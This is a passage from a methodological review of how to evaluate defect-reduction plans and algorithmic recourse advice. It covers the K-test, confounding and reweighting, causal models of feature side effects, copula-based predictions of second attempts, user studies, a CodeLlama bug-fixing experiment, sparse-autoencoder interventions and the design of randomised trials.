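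The K-test does provide some evidence about actionability. If most of the changes a planner recommends turn up in the next release, developers on that project are able and willing to make changes of that kind. *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning* describes overlap as a sanity check on whether recommendations are realistic, which seems the right use for it. Precision is the better measure for this purpose, provided it counts only metrics that changed. A very low precision, like the 0.3% for Shatnawi's plans, is a useful warning that developers rarely make such changes, although they might be able to if asked.

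Evidence about bugs is harder to get, but the original version of the test is a better starting point than the improvement score. Krishna and Menzies sorted files by their overlap with the plan and counted the bugs removed and added in each group separately, so the two can't cancel out. They report that more bugs disappeared than appeared among the files with the highest overlap with XTREE's plans in 14 of 18 datasets. These are their counts for the first of three trials on Ant:

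| Overlap with XTREE's plan | Bugs removed | Bugs added | Removed per bug added |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 25% | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| 25% to 50% | 33 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% to 75% | 27 | 2 | 13.5 |
| 75% or more | 62 | 4 | 15.5 |

Krishna and Menzies found that most of the removed bugs were in files where developers' changes had a high overlap with XTREE's plans. But most files had a high overlap, so most of the removed bugs would be in those files even if the plans made no difference. The ratio of removed to added bugs was almost as good in the files with the least overlap, though that ratio is based on a single added bug. This doesn't fit their summary that bug counts don't fall when developers' changes overlap very little with the plans.

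The test would be much more informative if researchers divided each count by the number of files in the group and calculated the overlap only over metrics that the plan or the developers changed. They could also compare the planners with two simple baselines, an empty plan and a forecast that each metric will change as it did between the previous two releases. If a planner's recommendations went with a larger fall in bugs per file than the forecast did, that would be evidence of an association. It would not show whether the recommended changes removed the bugs or developers made those changes in files that were going to improve anyway.

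## Estimating a plan's effect from observational data

Suppose developers carry out a plan on a file and the file then has fewer bugs. To know whether the plan helped, we would need to know how many bugs the file would have had without it. Let *Y*(1) be whether the file improves if the developers follow the plan, and *Y*(0) whether it improves if they don't. The plan's effect on this file is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Project records contain only one of these two values, because the developers either follow the plan or they don't.

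The average effect over many files is easier to estimate than the effect on a single file, because files whose developers didn't follow the plan can indicate what would have happened to the others without it. This only works if the two groups of files are alike in other respects, and they often aren't.

### A useless plan that looks effective

In this invented example, experienced developers maintain 100 files and less experienced developers maintain another 100.

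| Maintainers | Followed the plan | Of these, improved | Did not follow | Of these, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Others | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Experienced maintainers improve 60% of their files whether or not they follow the plan. The others improve 20% either way. So the plan does nothing, yet 52% of files improved where maintainers followed it, compared with 28% where they didn't. The whole difference comes from experience, which makes maintainers more likely both to follow the plan and to improve their files. Statisticians call this *confounding*. The K-test doesn't correct for it, so the difference would count in the plan's favour.

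Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If developers mostly use a good plan on their worst files, those files may still do worse than the rest.

One correction is to give more weight to the cases that are rare in their group. Let *e*(*x*) be the chance that developers follow the plan on a file with characteristics *x*, which is 0.8 for experienced maintainers and 0.2 for the others. Let *Aᵢ* be 1 if the developers of file *i* followed the plan and 0 if they didn't. The estimated shares of all *n* files that would improve with and without the plan are

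$$\hat{E}[Y(1)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{A_i Y_i}{e(x_i)}, \qquad \hat{E}[Y(0)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(1-A_i)\,Y_i}{1-e(x_i)}$$

This gives (48/0.8 + 4/0.2)/200 = 40% with the plan and (12/0.2 + 16/0.8)/200 = 40% without it, so the apparent benefit disappears.

Comparing files within each group would have worked just as well here. Reweighting is more useful when there are many characteristics and few files share all of them, but it then requires estimating *e*(*x*) with a model, which can be wrong.

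### Two assumptions behind reweighting

When only some refused applicants carry out the recommended changes, reweighting requires that an applicant's chance of doing so depend only on recorded features (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026, *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*). For some δ greater than zero, that chance must also lie between δ and 1 − δ for every kind of refused applicant.

The first assumption is that there are no unmeasured common causes. The twenty code metrics that Peng and Menzies used don't record who maintains a file, so an analyst with only those metrics would see 52% against 28% and could not adjust for the maintainer. Some datasets do record ownership and the number of developers, which helps. But a deadline or a change of staff can affect both the code and the bugs without being recorded in the metrics, and no test on the recorded data can rule this out.

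Adjusting for more variables doesn't always improve the estimate. The analyst should adjust only for characteristics the files had before the developers acted. If a plan works by making classes shorter, comparing files of the same final length would remove the benefit the analyst wants to measure.

The second assumption is that every group contains some files that followed the plan and some that didn't. If only one of the 100 files with less experienced maintainers had followed the plan, that file would stand for all 100, and the estimate for the group would be either 0% or 100%. If none had followed it, the formula would divide by zero.

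If a plan has no precedent on a project, no group has any cases of it to reweight, so its effect can't be estimated by reweighting the project's history. This is a better argument for TimeLIME's search for precedents than practicality. But precedents in one group are not enough. If only experienced maintainers have split up large classes, their results don't show what would happen if less experienced maintainers tried.

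### How one change affects other features

In credit, the lender knows the rule that turns features into a decision. An adviser who could predict all of an applicant's features after a change could therefore predict the decision too. Predicting those features is difficult because changing one often changes others.

The equations of a structural causal model, which improvement-focused recourse also uses, can predict these side effects. To represent an action, one replaces the changed feature's equation with the feature's new value and keeps the other equations. A causal diagram shows the same structure with arrows from causes to effects instead of equations.

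In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their expenditure by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and an expenditure of 0.5 is 0.5 short. Many planners assume *independently changeable features*, meaning that a change to one feature leaves all the others alone. Such a planner would recommend raising income by 0.5. But people who earn more usually spend more. If expenditure rises by α for each unit of extra income, the necessary rise δ satisfies

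$$\delta - \alpha\delta = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

If the applicant spends half of any extra income, their income has to rise by 1, twice what the planner recommended. If they spend all of it, no rise is enough.

The same assumption can also make a plan too demanding. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If the features were independent, the applicant would need either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. Suppose, however, that people in this population save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount. The calculation then has three steps:

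1. Infer the unobserved factor from the applicant's current features. The balance is $2,500 more than 30% of the salary.
2. Carry out the action, such as raising the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

The total is now exactly $225,000, so a salary increase of $10,000 is enough.

Karimi and colleagues proved that making the changes in a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't influence any others. They also separate features that nobody can change from those that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, which people can't set themselves but which is affected by their salary and savings. The outside risk estimate in the HELOC data is probably another example of an indirectly changeable feature.

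In a test on 50 people from a German credit dataset, ordinary counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than plans that used the causal equations when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The researchers assumed the causal diagram and fitted the equations to the data, so these figures show how much effort the equations could save if they were right.

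Estimating real improvement rather than gaming requires equations for the outcome as well as the features. Avasarala and colleagues, for example, calculate an action's effects on the features and on the true outcome separately, but they take the causal diagram as given. In defect prediction, modeling the outcome is the hardest step, because nobody has reliable equations for how coupling or class size produces bugs.

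### Where the equations come from

If the diagram is known and there are no unmeasured common causes, one can estimate side effects from ordinary records. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, give the formula. For an action *a* by a person with features *x*, the features that the action affects have the joint distribution

$$P(\text{affected features} \mid do(a),\, x) = \prod_r P(X_r \mid \text{direct causes of } X_r)$$

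The analyst learns how each affected feature depends on its direct causes, then works through the diagram from causes to effects, filling in the new values.

The causal diagram is harder to get from data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings and debts are related. The records fit two diagrams equally well, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The plan that takes the least effort under each diagram fails under the other, but a plan that sets both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

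They therefore search for plans that succeed under every diagram that fits the data, or at least under a chosen share of them. In their largest simulation, 20 features formed a chain, 20 diagrams fitted equally well, and the researchers knew which one was true. These are the results for 1,000 people who needed a plan:

| Requirement | People who received a plan | Plans that really worked |
|---|---|---|
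| Success under all 20 diagrams | 341 | 251 (74%) |
| Success under at least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 (42%) |

The looser requirement gave more people a plan but helped fewer of them, because the true diagram could be among the four under which a plan was allowed to fail. The success rate varied so much between the ten runs that, in most runs, either nearly all the plans must have worked or nearly all must have failed. Yet all 436 plans passed a fresh check against the equations the researchers had fitted. Passing that check was poor evidence that a plan would work, as it is when a model is used to evaluate its own plans.

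Results were better in a simulation of loans with only four possible diagrams. When applicants could raise their savings directly, 937 of 1,000 received a plan that worked under all four diagrams, and nearly all of those plans actually succeeded. Only 200 received such a plan when they couldn't raise their savings directly. Both simulations assume that there are no unmeasured common causes and that the true diagram is among the candidates.

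### Same data, different result for the same person

Even the correct diagram may not be enough to estimate a plan's effect. Plečko and colleagues compare two models in which a yes-or-no feature *X*, such as whether the applicant has taken a course in managing money, affects a score *W*. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 1. An unobserved factor *U* follows a standard normal distribution.

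| | Score without the course | Score with the course |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | *U* | 1 + *U* |
| Model B | *U* | 1 − *U* |

Because *U* is symmetric around zero, 1 + *U* and 1 − *U* have the same distribution. The two models therefore produce identical records, and even an experiment that assigned the course at random and measured everybody once would give the same results under both. But if an applicant scored 0.5 without the course, their *U* is 0.5. The course would raise their score to 1.5 and get them approved under model A, but would leave it at 0.5 under model B.

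The models' predictions still differ when averaged over refused applicants. Model A implies that the course would get 41% of them approved, and model B implies 59%. The lender would want to know the true percentage before recommending the course, but can't calculate it from records in which each person appears once.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", a hierarchy with patterns in data at the bottom, the effects of actions in the middle, and questions about what would have happened to one individual at the top. Each higher level requires stronger assumptions, many of which cannot be tested directly.

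Karimi and colleagues had used a similar pair of models to prove that, if a change affects other features, a plan's success can in general be guaranteed only by someone who knows the true equations. No amount or type of data can replace them. They proposed two ways to manage the uncertainty:

- *Individual plans* average over many sets of equations that fit the data, on the assumption that unobserved factors are simply added on and follow a normal distribution.
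- *Group-based plans* drop that assumption and use the average effect on people who share the features that the action doesn't affect.

Both can demand a safety margin. With *h* for the lender's score and 0.5 for its threshold, the plan must satisfy

$$E[h] \ge 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\text{Var}[h]}$$

where a larger γ makes the advice more cautious. Here are results from a simulation of loan applications with seven features and a logistic regression as the lender's model:

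| How the planner obtained its equations | Plans that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One linear fit | 19% | 15.4 |
| One flexible fit | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many fits (individual) | 100% | 18.0 |
| Group averages, using a neural network | 94% | 23.7 |

The plans based on a single fit required slightly smaller changes than those based on the true equations, so many of them probably fell just short of approval. A safety margin prevents this but requires modestly larger changes. The 19% success rate is an extreme case, since plans based on a single fit succeeded 80% to 94% of the time with two other types of lender's model.

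### Why a second attempt is different

All these calculations for individuals estimate what would have happened if the person's features had been different the first time. But a refused applicant applies again later, when other things may also have changed. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam after skipping the teaching assistants' office hours. The student is advised to attend them and retakes the exam two weeks later. Their ability is the same, but their sleep and stress may have changed. They could even pass without following the advice.

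In the numerical version, the exam score is

$$T = X + 2\,U_{\text{ability}} - U_{\text{stress}} + U_{\text{sleep}}$$

where *X* is 1 for students who attend office hours and 0 for the rest, each unobserved factor follows a standard normal distribution, and the pass mark is 1. Suppose that a student scored 0 without attending.

If everything else had been the same, attending would have raised the score to exactly 1, so the student would certainly have passed. On a real second attempt, stress and sleep take new values. If the student attends, the score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, so the chance of passing is 50%, compared with 29% if the student ignores the advice. Attending therefore raises the chance of passing by 21 percentage points, rather than the 100 points implied by the pure counterfactual.

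The chance also depends on an ability that nobody observes. A student with an ability of 1 who had a stressful fortnight and slept badly could also have scored 0. For that student, the chance of passing after attending is 92%. (The paper gives 76%, but the calculation leaves out the factor of 2 in front of ability.)

Low scores also tend to rise on their own, just as files chosen because they had many bugs tend to have fewer in the next release. A student who scored −3 without attending would score about −2 on average next time, even with no change in behaviour.

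Plečko and colleagues write that earlier work ignored such changes. That isn't entirely fair to Karimi and colleagues, who noted that circumstances may change between loan applications and suggested using group averages in those cases. But their individual plans keep every unobserved factor fixed, and their group-based plans treat the unobserved factors behind the affected features as entirely new. The exam example falls between the two, since circumstances change while ability stays the same.

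### When old data can predict second attempts

Data from first attempts can still be useful if two *stability conditions* hold:

- For features that the plan doesn't affect, the unobserved factors stay exactly the same.
- For features that it does affect, the permanent part of the unobserved factors stays the same, and the circumstances come from the same distribution as before.

It follows that among people with the same values of a feature's causes, the feature has the same distribution on a second attempt as on a first. A lender can predict the savings of someone whose income rises to £40,000 by looking at the savings of people who already earn £40,000.

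The conditions fail if people do better on a second test because they have practised, or if retaking an exam is more stressful. In a variant of the example, students retaking the exam have more stress and less sleep, and each lowers the average score by 1. If every student attended office hours, the average would then be −1 instead of the 1 predicted from the old data.

The requirement that unaffected features keep exactly the same unobserved factors seems too strong for credit. An applicant may need a year to pay off a debt, and in that time their rent or job could change for unrelated reasons. Beretta argues more generally that actions take time to have effects, and that causal models used for advice should include this delay.

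Stability gives the range of possible results but not where in this range a particular person will end up. Plečko and colleagues estimate this from the person's rank:

1. For each affected feature, find the person's rank among people with the same causes. For example, their savings might be at the 30th percentile for their income.
2. Draw a new rank that is related to the old one.
3. Take the value at the new rank among people with the new income.
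4. Repeat this many times and count how often the lender's model approves the result.

The second step uses a *copula*, a function that describes how two ranks are related. They chose Frank's copula, which gives the probability that the old rank is at most *u* and the new one at most *v*:

$$C_\theta(u,v) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log\left[1 + \frac{(e^{-\theta u}-1)(e^{-\theta v}-1)}{e^{-\theta}-1}\right]$$

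The parameter θ determines the rank correlation τ. At τ = 1 everyone keeps their rank, and at τ = 0 the new rank is unrelated to the old one. The money-management models are the two extremes, with τ = 1 in model A and τ = −1 in model B, which reverses everyone's rank. Records of single applications don't determine τ, so the analyst has to try several values to see how much the answer changes.

The paper states that a person's expected new rank equals their old one whenever τ is between 0 and 1, which can't be right. If each new rank varied around the old one, the new ranks would be more spread out than the old ones, but both are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Low ranks must therefore tend to rise and high ranks to fall, as the exam scores do.

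Plečko and colleagues applied the method to the HELOC data on 10,459 applicants, using the ten features that mattered most to their model. They selected refused applicants who had paid on time on fewer than 70% of their credit accounts and whose balances were above 50% of their credit limits. The plan was to raise the first figure to 85% and lower the second to 20%. They simulated 100 results per person for each of four values of τ from 0.7 to 1, and the predictions became more spread out as τ fell.

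This illustrates the method, but the plan is hardly practical. Someone who has paid late on 6 of 20 accounts has a clean record on 70% of them. To reach 85%, they would have to open another 20 accounts and never pay late on any, unless the old records expire first.

### Learning from people who tried again

A lender can estimate a plan's effect better if it records the same people before and after they carry out the plan. With these paired records, which Plečko and colleagues call *recourse data*, the lender can estimate τ and test whether Frank's copula fits. If unobserved factors hardly changed between attempts, the lender could even tell whether model A or model B was right.

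If the copula doesn't fit, the lender can learn the new value of each feature directly from its old value and from the old and new values of its causes. For linear models, the researchers proved that including the old values reduces the unpredictable part of the variance from σ² to

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2$$

once there are enough data, where ρ is the correlation between the unobserved factors before and after. In the exam example, ρ is 2/3, so knowing the first score reduces the variance from 6 to 10/3.

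The HELOC data contain no second applications, so the researchers simulated them in two versions. In version A, old and new ranks followed Frank's copula with τ = 2/3. In version B, each new rank fell at random between the old rank and the top, so everybody improved and the stability conditions failed. They ran the test of fit 100 times on each version, with 5,000 first applications and 500 pairs. The test raised false alarms at about the intended rate in version A and usually detected the problem in version B. A failed test doesn't show whether the cause is the wrong copula, a violation of stability or an error in the causal diagram.

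They then compared three ways of predicting the results in version B, using 10,000 first applications and a second one from everyone who had been unsuccessful. For each of 50 test applicants, they measured how far the predicted distribution was from the true one. The method that used the old values came closest. Ignoring the old values was worse, and relying on Frank's copula, which wrongly described how the two attempts are related, was worse still.

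Software projects have many such pairs, because every file that survives into the next release is measured twice. The K-test uses these pairs only to score plans. Researchers could also use them to estimate how changing one of a file's metrics affects the others, though they would still have to account for who maintains the file.

Measuring a plan's effect also requires pairs from people who didn't follow it. In the exam example, 50% of students with a first score of 0 pass after attending office hours, but 29% would have passed anyway. Estimating that 29% requires second attempts by students who ignored the advice, and those students may be less motivated. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded motivation, and Plečko and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Randomly choosing who receives the advice would make students who receive it and students who don't comparable in motivation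 too.

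## Testing by carrying out the change

The most direct way to find out whether a recommended change works is to make it, but few researchers have done so. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) use two scales to rate research that explains AI models. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action is useful. Plans based on attribution scores are very concrete but have little validation. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to carry out the actions they propose, show the effects in realistic settings, and compare them with standard alternatives as well as with other explanation methods.

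The whole purpose of a planner is to give advice, so planners can't be defended as curiosity-driven work. Some researchers argue that such work is justified because nobody can predict which techniques will turn out to be useful, and Orgad and colleagues accept that not all research has to lead to immediate action.

| Test | What happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | People rate a plan or an explanation | Whether they like it and expect to use it |
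| Task with users | People make decisions with and without it | Whether their decisions improve |
| Sandbox | Someone changes a copy of the code or the model | What the change does there |
| Randomised trial in use | Chance determines who receives a plan | Whether giving people the plan improves the outcome |

### What practitioners say

When Rajapaksha and colleagues surveyed practitioners for SQAPlanner, 86% considered planning for software quality important, but 66% found it time-consuming and 58% found it difficult. According to the summary in *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning*, 52% to 80% found the proposed guidance useful and 52% to 72% were willing to adopt it. Recommended changes were among the most popular types of guidance, as were the current practices that count towards a prediction of "defective", which LIME already provides.

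In a second survey, 80% of respondents said that SQAPlanner's display was better at providing actionable guidance than Microsoft's Code Defect AI. Microsoft's tool showed LIME's top factors without suggesting any changes, so the question strongly favored SQAPlanner. Between 63% and 90% of respondents also agreed with each of seven statements taken from SQAPlanner's guidance. They may have agreed only because the guidance repeats what developers already believe, and common beliefs about bugs are not always right.

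Practitioners' stated willingness to follow a plan leaves most of the important questions open. People who agree to a plan in a survey may not follow it when it takes days of refactoring close to a deadline. Those who adopt a tool may abandon it after a few bad plans. Even if everybody follows the plans, the code may have as many bugs as before.

### Studies with users

*XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested a plugin for the code editor VS Code that merges the often conflicting explanations of LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. The plugin shows three, five or ten features, depending on how many the model uses. It gives priority to features that the explainers rank alike and give the same sign. If too few features qualify, it accepts agreement among a majority of the explainers.

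In the researchers' example with seven features, the final merged list of five oddly includes one to which both LIME and BreakDown give a contribution of zero. Merging also can't correct a mistake that the explainers share.

In the study, 37 of the 42 practitioners installed the plugin. Of these, 32 chose the merged view as their default, 33 said they would definitely recommend the tool, and 92% agreed that it increased their trust. The researchers recruited just over half of the 42 through their professional contacts and referrals, which may have made the ratings more favorable. The results are ratings and preferences, so they don't show whether anyone found or fixed more bugs.

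Roy and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the explanations on a five-point scale. The merged explanations scored highest for completeness and relevance, by 0.07 and 0.03 points, and SHAP's scored highest for clarity. These differences are too small to matter much. More usefully, GPT-5 repeatedly noted in its comments that none of the explanations gave developers concrete next steps.

Greater trust is not necessarily a benefit. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of 3,735 cases of people working with AI, found that explanations based on Shapley values made analysts more confident without improving their performance. If the same is true of developers, the 92% figure could be a warning sign. A simple test would be to give developers flagged files, with a plan for only half of them, and count the bugs they find in an hour.

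People may also use explanations in ways that have little to do with changing features. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI system, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. From the interviews, the researchers catalogued 60 actions and the 12 kinds of information people would use to take them.

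Most of these actions are mental, such as comparing the system's output with one's own knowledge or deciding whether to rely on it. The researchers counted 2,190 mentions of mental actions, 270 of actions in the outside world, such as consulting a colleague, and 200 of interactions with the system. One doctor said they would trust the system more after seeing which variables it used, but acknowledged that this was not "an active verb."

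These were professionals deciding about other people, so their needs differ from those of a refused applicant. They only described what they would do, using a mock-up whose buttons didn't work. Mansi and colleagues suggest that developers of AI systems use the catalogue to record the action each piece of information should lead to, and then check whether users take that action. Designers of planners could do the same, and would then notice if developers read a plan and felt better informed but changed nothing.

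### Giving plans to a code-writing model

*Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning* tests CounterACT's plans by having a language model edit the code. The researchers randomly selected 40 bugs from the Apache project Kafka. They gave Meta's 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model the buggy code, a commit message and CounterACT's plan. For comparison, they also gave it only the code and the message. They counted a bug as fixed if the suggested code passed the test cases for the buggy method.

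| | Passed without the plan | Failed without the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the plan | 14 | 14 |
| Failed with the plan | 0 | 12 |

The model fixed 28 bugs with the plans and 14 without them. A difference this one-sided would be very unlikely by chance. Because a language model's answers vary, the researchers also ran each prompt ten times, and the difference held up. They attribute some of the remaining failures to bugs involving other classes, which the prompt didn't include.

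It is less clear why the plans helped. One of the bugs was in a method that checks whether a batch of messages has room for another record. The method calculated the record's size as if it had no headers (extra data attached to a message), and the fix was to pass in the real headers. CounterACT's plan was to increase the number of parameters and keep every other metric unchanged, which comes close to describing the fix. The model repaired the method when it was given the plan, but without the plan it left the bug in place and suggested logging a message when there was no room.

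In this case, the content of the plan probably made the difference. But the plans also made the prompts longer and included instructions to alter the code's structure, and either might have helped with other bugs. The researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model a plan written for a different bug, so that the prompt had the same length and form but the wrong content. If the model still fixed nearly 28 bugs, the specific recommendations would not matter.

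The researchers also acknowledge that CodeLlama's training data may have included Kafka's real fixes. This applies to both conditions, but a hint such as "add a parameter" could help the model reproduce one of those fixes. CodeLlama is also far weaker than current models, which might fix most of these bugs without a plan.

Still, this is better evidence than a changed prediction, because the edited code had to work. But the experiment covers a narrower task than defect prediction, since someone had already found each bug and the method that contained it. A team with a flagged file usually doesn't know what is wrong, or whether anything is. The plans also came from mined rules, so the experiment doesn't test advice based on attribution scores. Giving the same model TimeLIME's plans for the same 40 bugs would be an easy way to test such advice.

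### Interventions inside neural networks

Researchers can test attribution scores much more easily inside a language model. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few internal features, drawn from thousands. Each feature is a direction in the activations and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers can turn a feature up or down, run the model again and compare the outputs, with no confounding because everything else stays the same.

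Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, did this with GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. The eleven tasks included simple arithmetic and completing sentences such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Their attribution score is simpler than SHAP or LIME: it is the effect that the model's slope predicts for a specified change. If *H* stands for the activations, Δ(*H*) for the change and *F* for the model's output (the log-probability of the right answer), the score is

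$$\alpha = E\bigl[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

For very small changes, the scores matched the measured effects almost perfectly. They had the right sign for all 380 feature-task pairs, and the median ratio of effect to score was between 1.000 and 1.001 for each model. This mainly confirms that the calculations were correct, because a slope is by definition the effect of a tiny change. The changes typically altered the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent.

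Larger changes are a real test. Guo and colleagues shifted each feature by its largest observed activation, and then by five times that amount. They tested features chosen by a standard discovery method and features chosen by the slope of a *linear probe*, a regression of the output on the feature across ordinary prompts. The ranges cover the four models:

| Features chosen by | Size of the shift | Score off by more than half | Model's top answer changed |
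|---|---|---|---|
| discovery method | one largest activation | 4–24% of pairs | 5–22% of the time |
| discovery method | five times that | 65–74% | 30–68% |
| probe slope | one largest activation | 7–15% | 2–7% |
| probe slope | five times that | 39–60% | 15–34% |

The scores were therefore mostly reliable for changes that rarely altered the model's answer, and much less reliable for changes large enough to alter it often. This is a problem for using slopes as advice, because a refused applicant needs a change that alters the decision. The exact limits won't carry over to credit or defect models, but accuracy for small changes doesn't show that the scores are reliable for large ones, such as halving the size of a class.

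Relying on patterns in the data was even worse. For the features with the steepest probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small change, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of these features, depending on the model. Even for the largest shifts, the attribution score was closer to the measured effect than the probe slope was in at least 95% of cases.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP itself. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict whether a film review was positive, using GPT-2 Small's internal features as inputs. They used SHAP to explain both classifiers. Then they turned up each of 116 features and measured how much this shifted GPT-2 towards "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

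The size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the measured effects for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural network, so SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered. It gave no indication of the direction of the effects, for which the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. Of eleven distinct tests of SHAP and other methods, four remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

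For the neural network, SHAP and two slope-based methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that the methods have found the features with real effects. This undermines the idea behind merging explanations, as XMENTOR does, although a merged list may still be less confusing.

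They also edited reviews so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, a feature that the edit changed outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, this fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. If this holds more widely, attribution scores are better at picking up what a case contains than what it lacks. Advice often concerns something that is missing, such as a guarantor.

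Part of the mismatch between SHAP's scores and the measured effects may come from the classifiers rather than from SHAP. SHAP explained the classifiers, but the researchers measured the effects in GPT-2, and the classifiers may not reflect how GPT-2 works. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the scores and measuring the effects on the same output. Advice about bugs has a similar problem, because it comes from explaining a defect predictor, which may not reflect what causes the bugs.

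### Trials in real use

A limited search of research preprints found no randomised or field trial of attribution-based advice in lending, education, health or software, though such trials may exist elsewhere. Related schemes and experiments do exist. For example, Apple invites some people it has refused a credit card to join a programme called Path to Apple Card, which *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites as an example of recourse. Comparing invited and uninvited applicants would not show whether the programme works, because Apple doesn't choose whom to invite at random.

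*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two experiments with job recommendations in the French region of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes. The researchers invited 102,314 job seekers in 2022 and 150,000 in 2023, and about a fifth agreed to take part each time. They randomly assigned which algorithm chose the jobs each person saw, then tracked clicks, applications and hires.

The recommendations weren't based on attribution scores, but the design would suit a trial of plans, with two changes. The trial should add a group that gets no recommendations. The experiments had no such group, so they can show which algorithm did best but not whether any of them was better than giving no recommendations. In the second experiment, the employment service's existing method also couldn't produce the planned ten recommendations for some people, which ruled out comparisons across the full sample. Planners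 often fail to find a plan, so the trial should also count everyone assigned to a planner, including the people for whom it found nothing.

### A trial for software teams

A trial of plans for reducing bugs could randomly divide flagged files into three groups. Developers would receive only the warning for the first group, a plan based on attribution scores for the second, and a dummy plan for the third. The dummy plan would have the same length and format but contain changes that developers often make, chosen without the model. This control is needed because any plan may make developers look harder at a file and find bugs unrelated to the recommended changes. For a fourth group, developers could receive advice from a language model that has seen the code but no attribution scores, the kind of standard alternative Orgad and colleagues have in mind.

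The researchers would record the metrics, to see whether developers followed the plans, and the hours the changes took. The main outcome would be the number of bugs that people report after the next release, including bugs in new files that developers split off from the old ones. The people who count the bugs shouldn't know which group a file was in. If developers are likely to apply advice about one file to others, it is better to randomise whole teams, although that takes many more files.

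Suppose that 40% of files improve without a plan and that following one would raise this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

files, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares that improve. That comes to 384 files per group if developers follow every plan. If they follow only half, 45% of the files with plans improve, and each group needs about 1,530.

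Comparing only the files whose developers followed the plan with the rest would bring back confounding. The researchers should first compare the groups as assigned, which gives a difference of 5 percentage points. If nobody in the other group made the recommended changes, dividing this difference by the share who followed the plan gives the effect of following it, 5/0.5 = 10 points. This calculation is valid only if a plan has no effect on files whose developers ignore it.

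A planner that did well on the K-test may be especially hard to evaluate this way, because developers already make many of the changes it recommends. Suppose that all of the files with a plan get the recommended changes, but so do 74% of the files without one, in line with TimeLIME's precision. If the true benefit of the changes is 10 points, the groups differ by only 2.6 points, and the trial needs about 5,600 files per group. The 2.6-point difference is also the relevant figure for a team deciding whether to buy the planner, because the team would get the rest of the benefit anyway.

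### A trial for lenders

A lender could randomly assign refused applicants to groups. All of them would receive the legally required reasons for the refusal. One group would also receive a plan based on SHAP scores, and another would receive a plan that the lender found by querying its model directly. Comparing these two groups would show whether attribution scores add anything to a direct search.

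The researchers would then record what people changed, how much effort it took, whether they reapplied and whether the lender accepted them. They should also follow the people who tried and failed, since a plan that helps some applicants may waste a year of other applicants' effort.

Repayment is harder to measure because the lender sees it only for people who get a loan. If one plan leads to more approvals, comparing default rates among the approved would mean comparing different kinds of borrowers. To avoid this, the lender could approve a small random sample of reapplicants whatever their scores, or researchers could check whether everyone in the trial keeps up with their other debts.

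Randomising after the refusal also misses possible harm to people who would otherwise have been accepted. In the theoretical model of *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, a lender does best by rejecting people with low scores, accepting those with high scores and offering recourse to those in between. Some of those in between would otherwise have been refused, so they gain a chance at a loan. Others would have been accepted outright and now have to meet a burdensome requirement to get the same loan. A trial could detect this harm by introducing the whole programme in randomly chosen regions and comparing all applicants there with all applicants elsewhere. If the lender can fund only a fixed number of loans in each region, the comparison would also include people who lose their place to someone who followed a plan.
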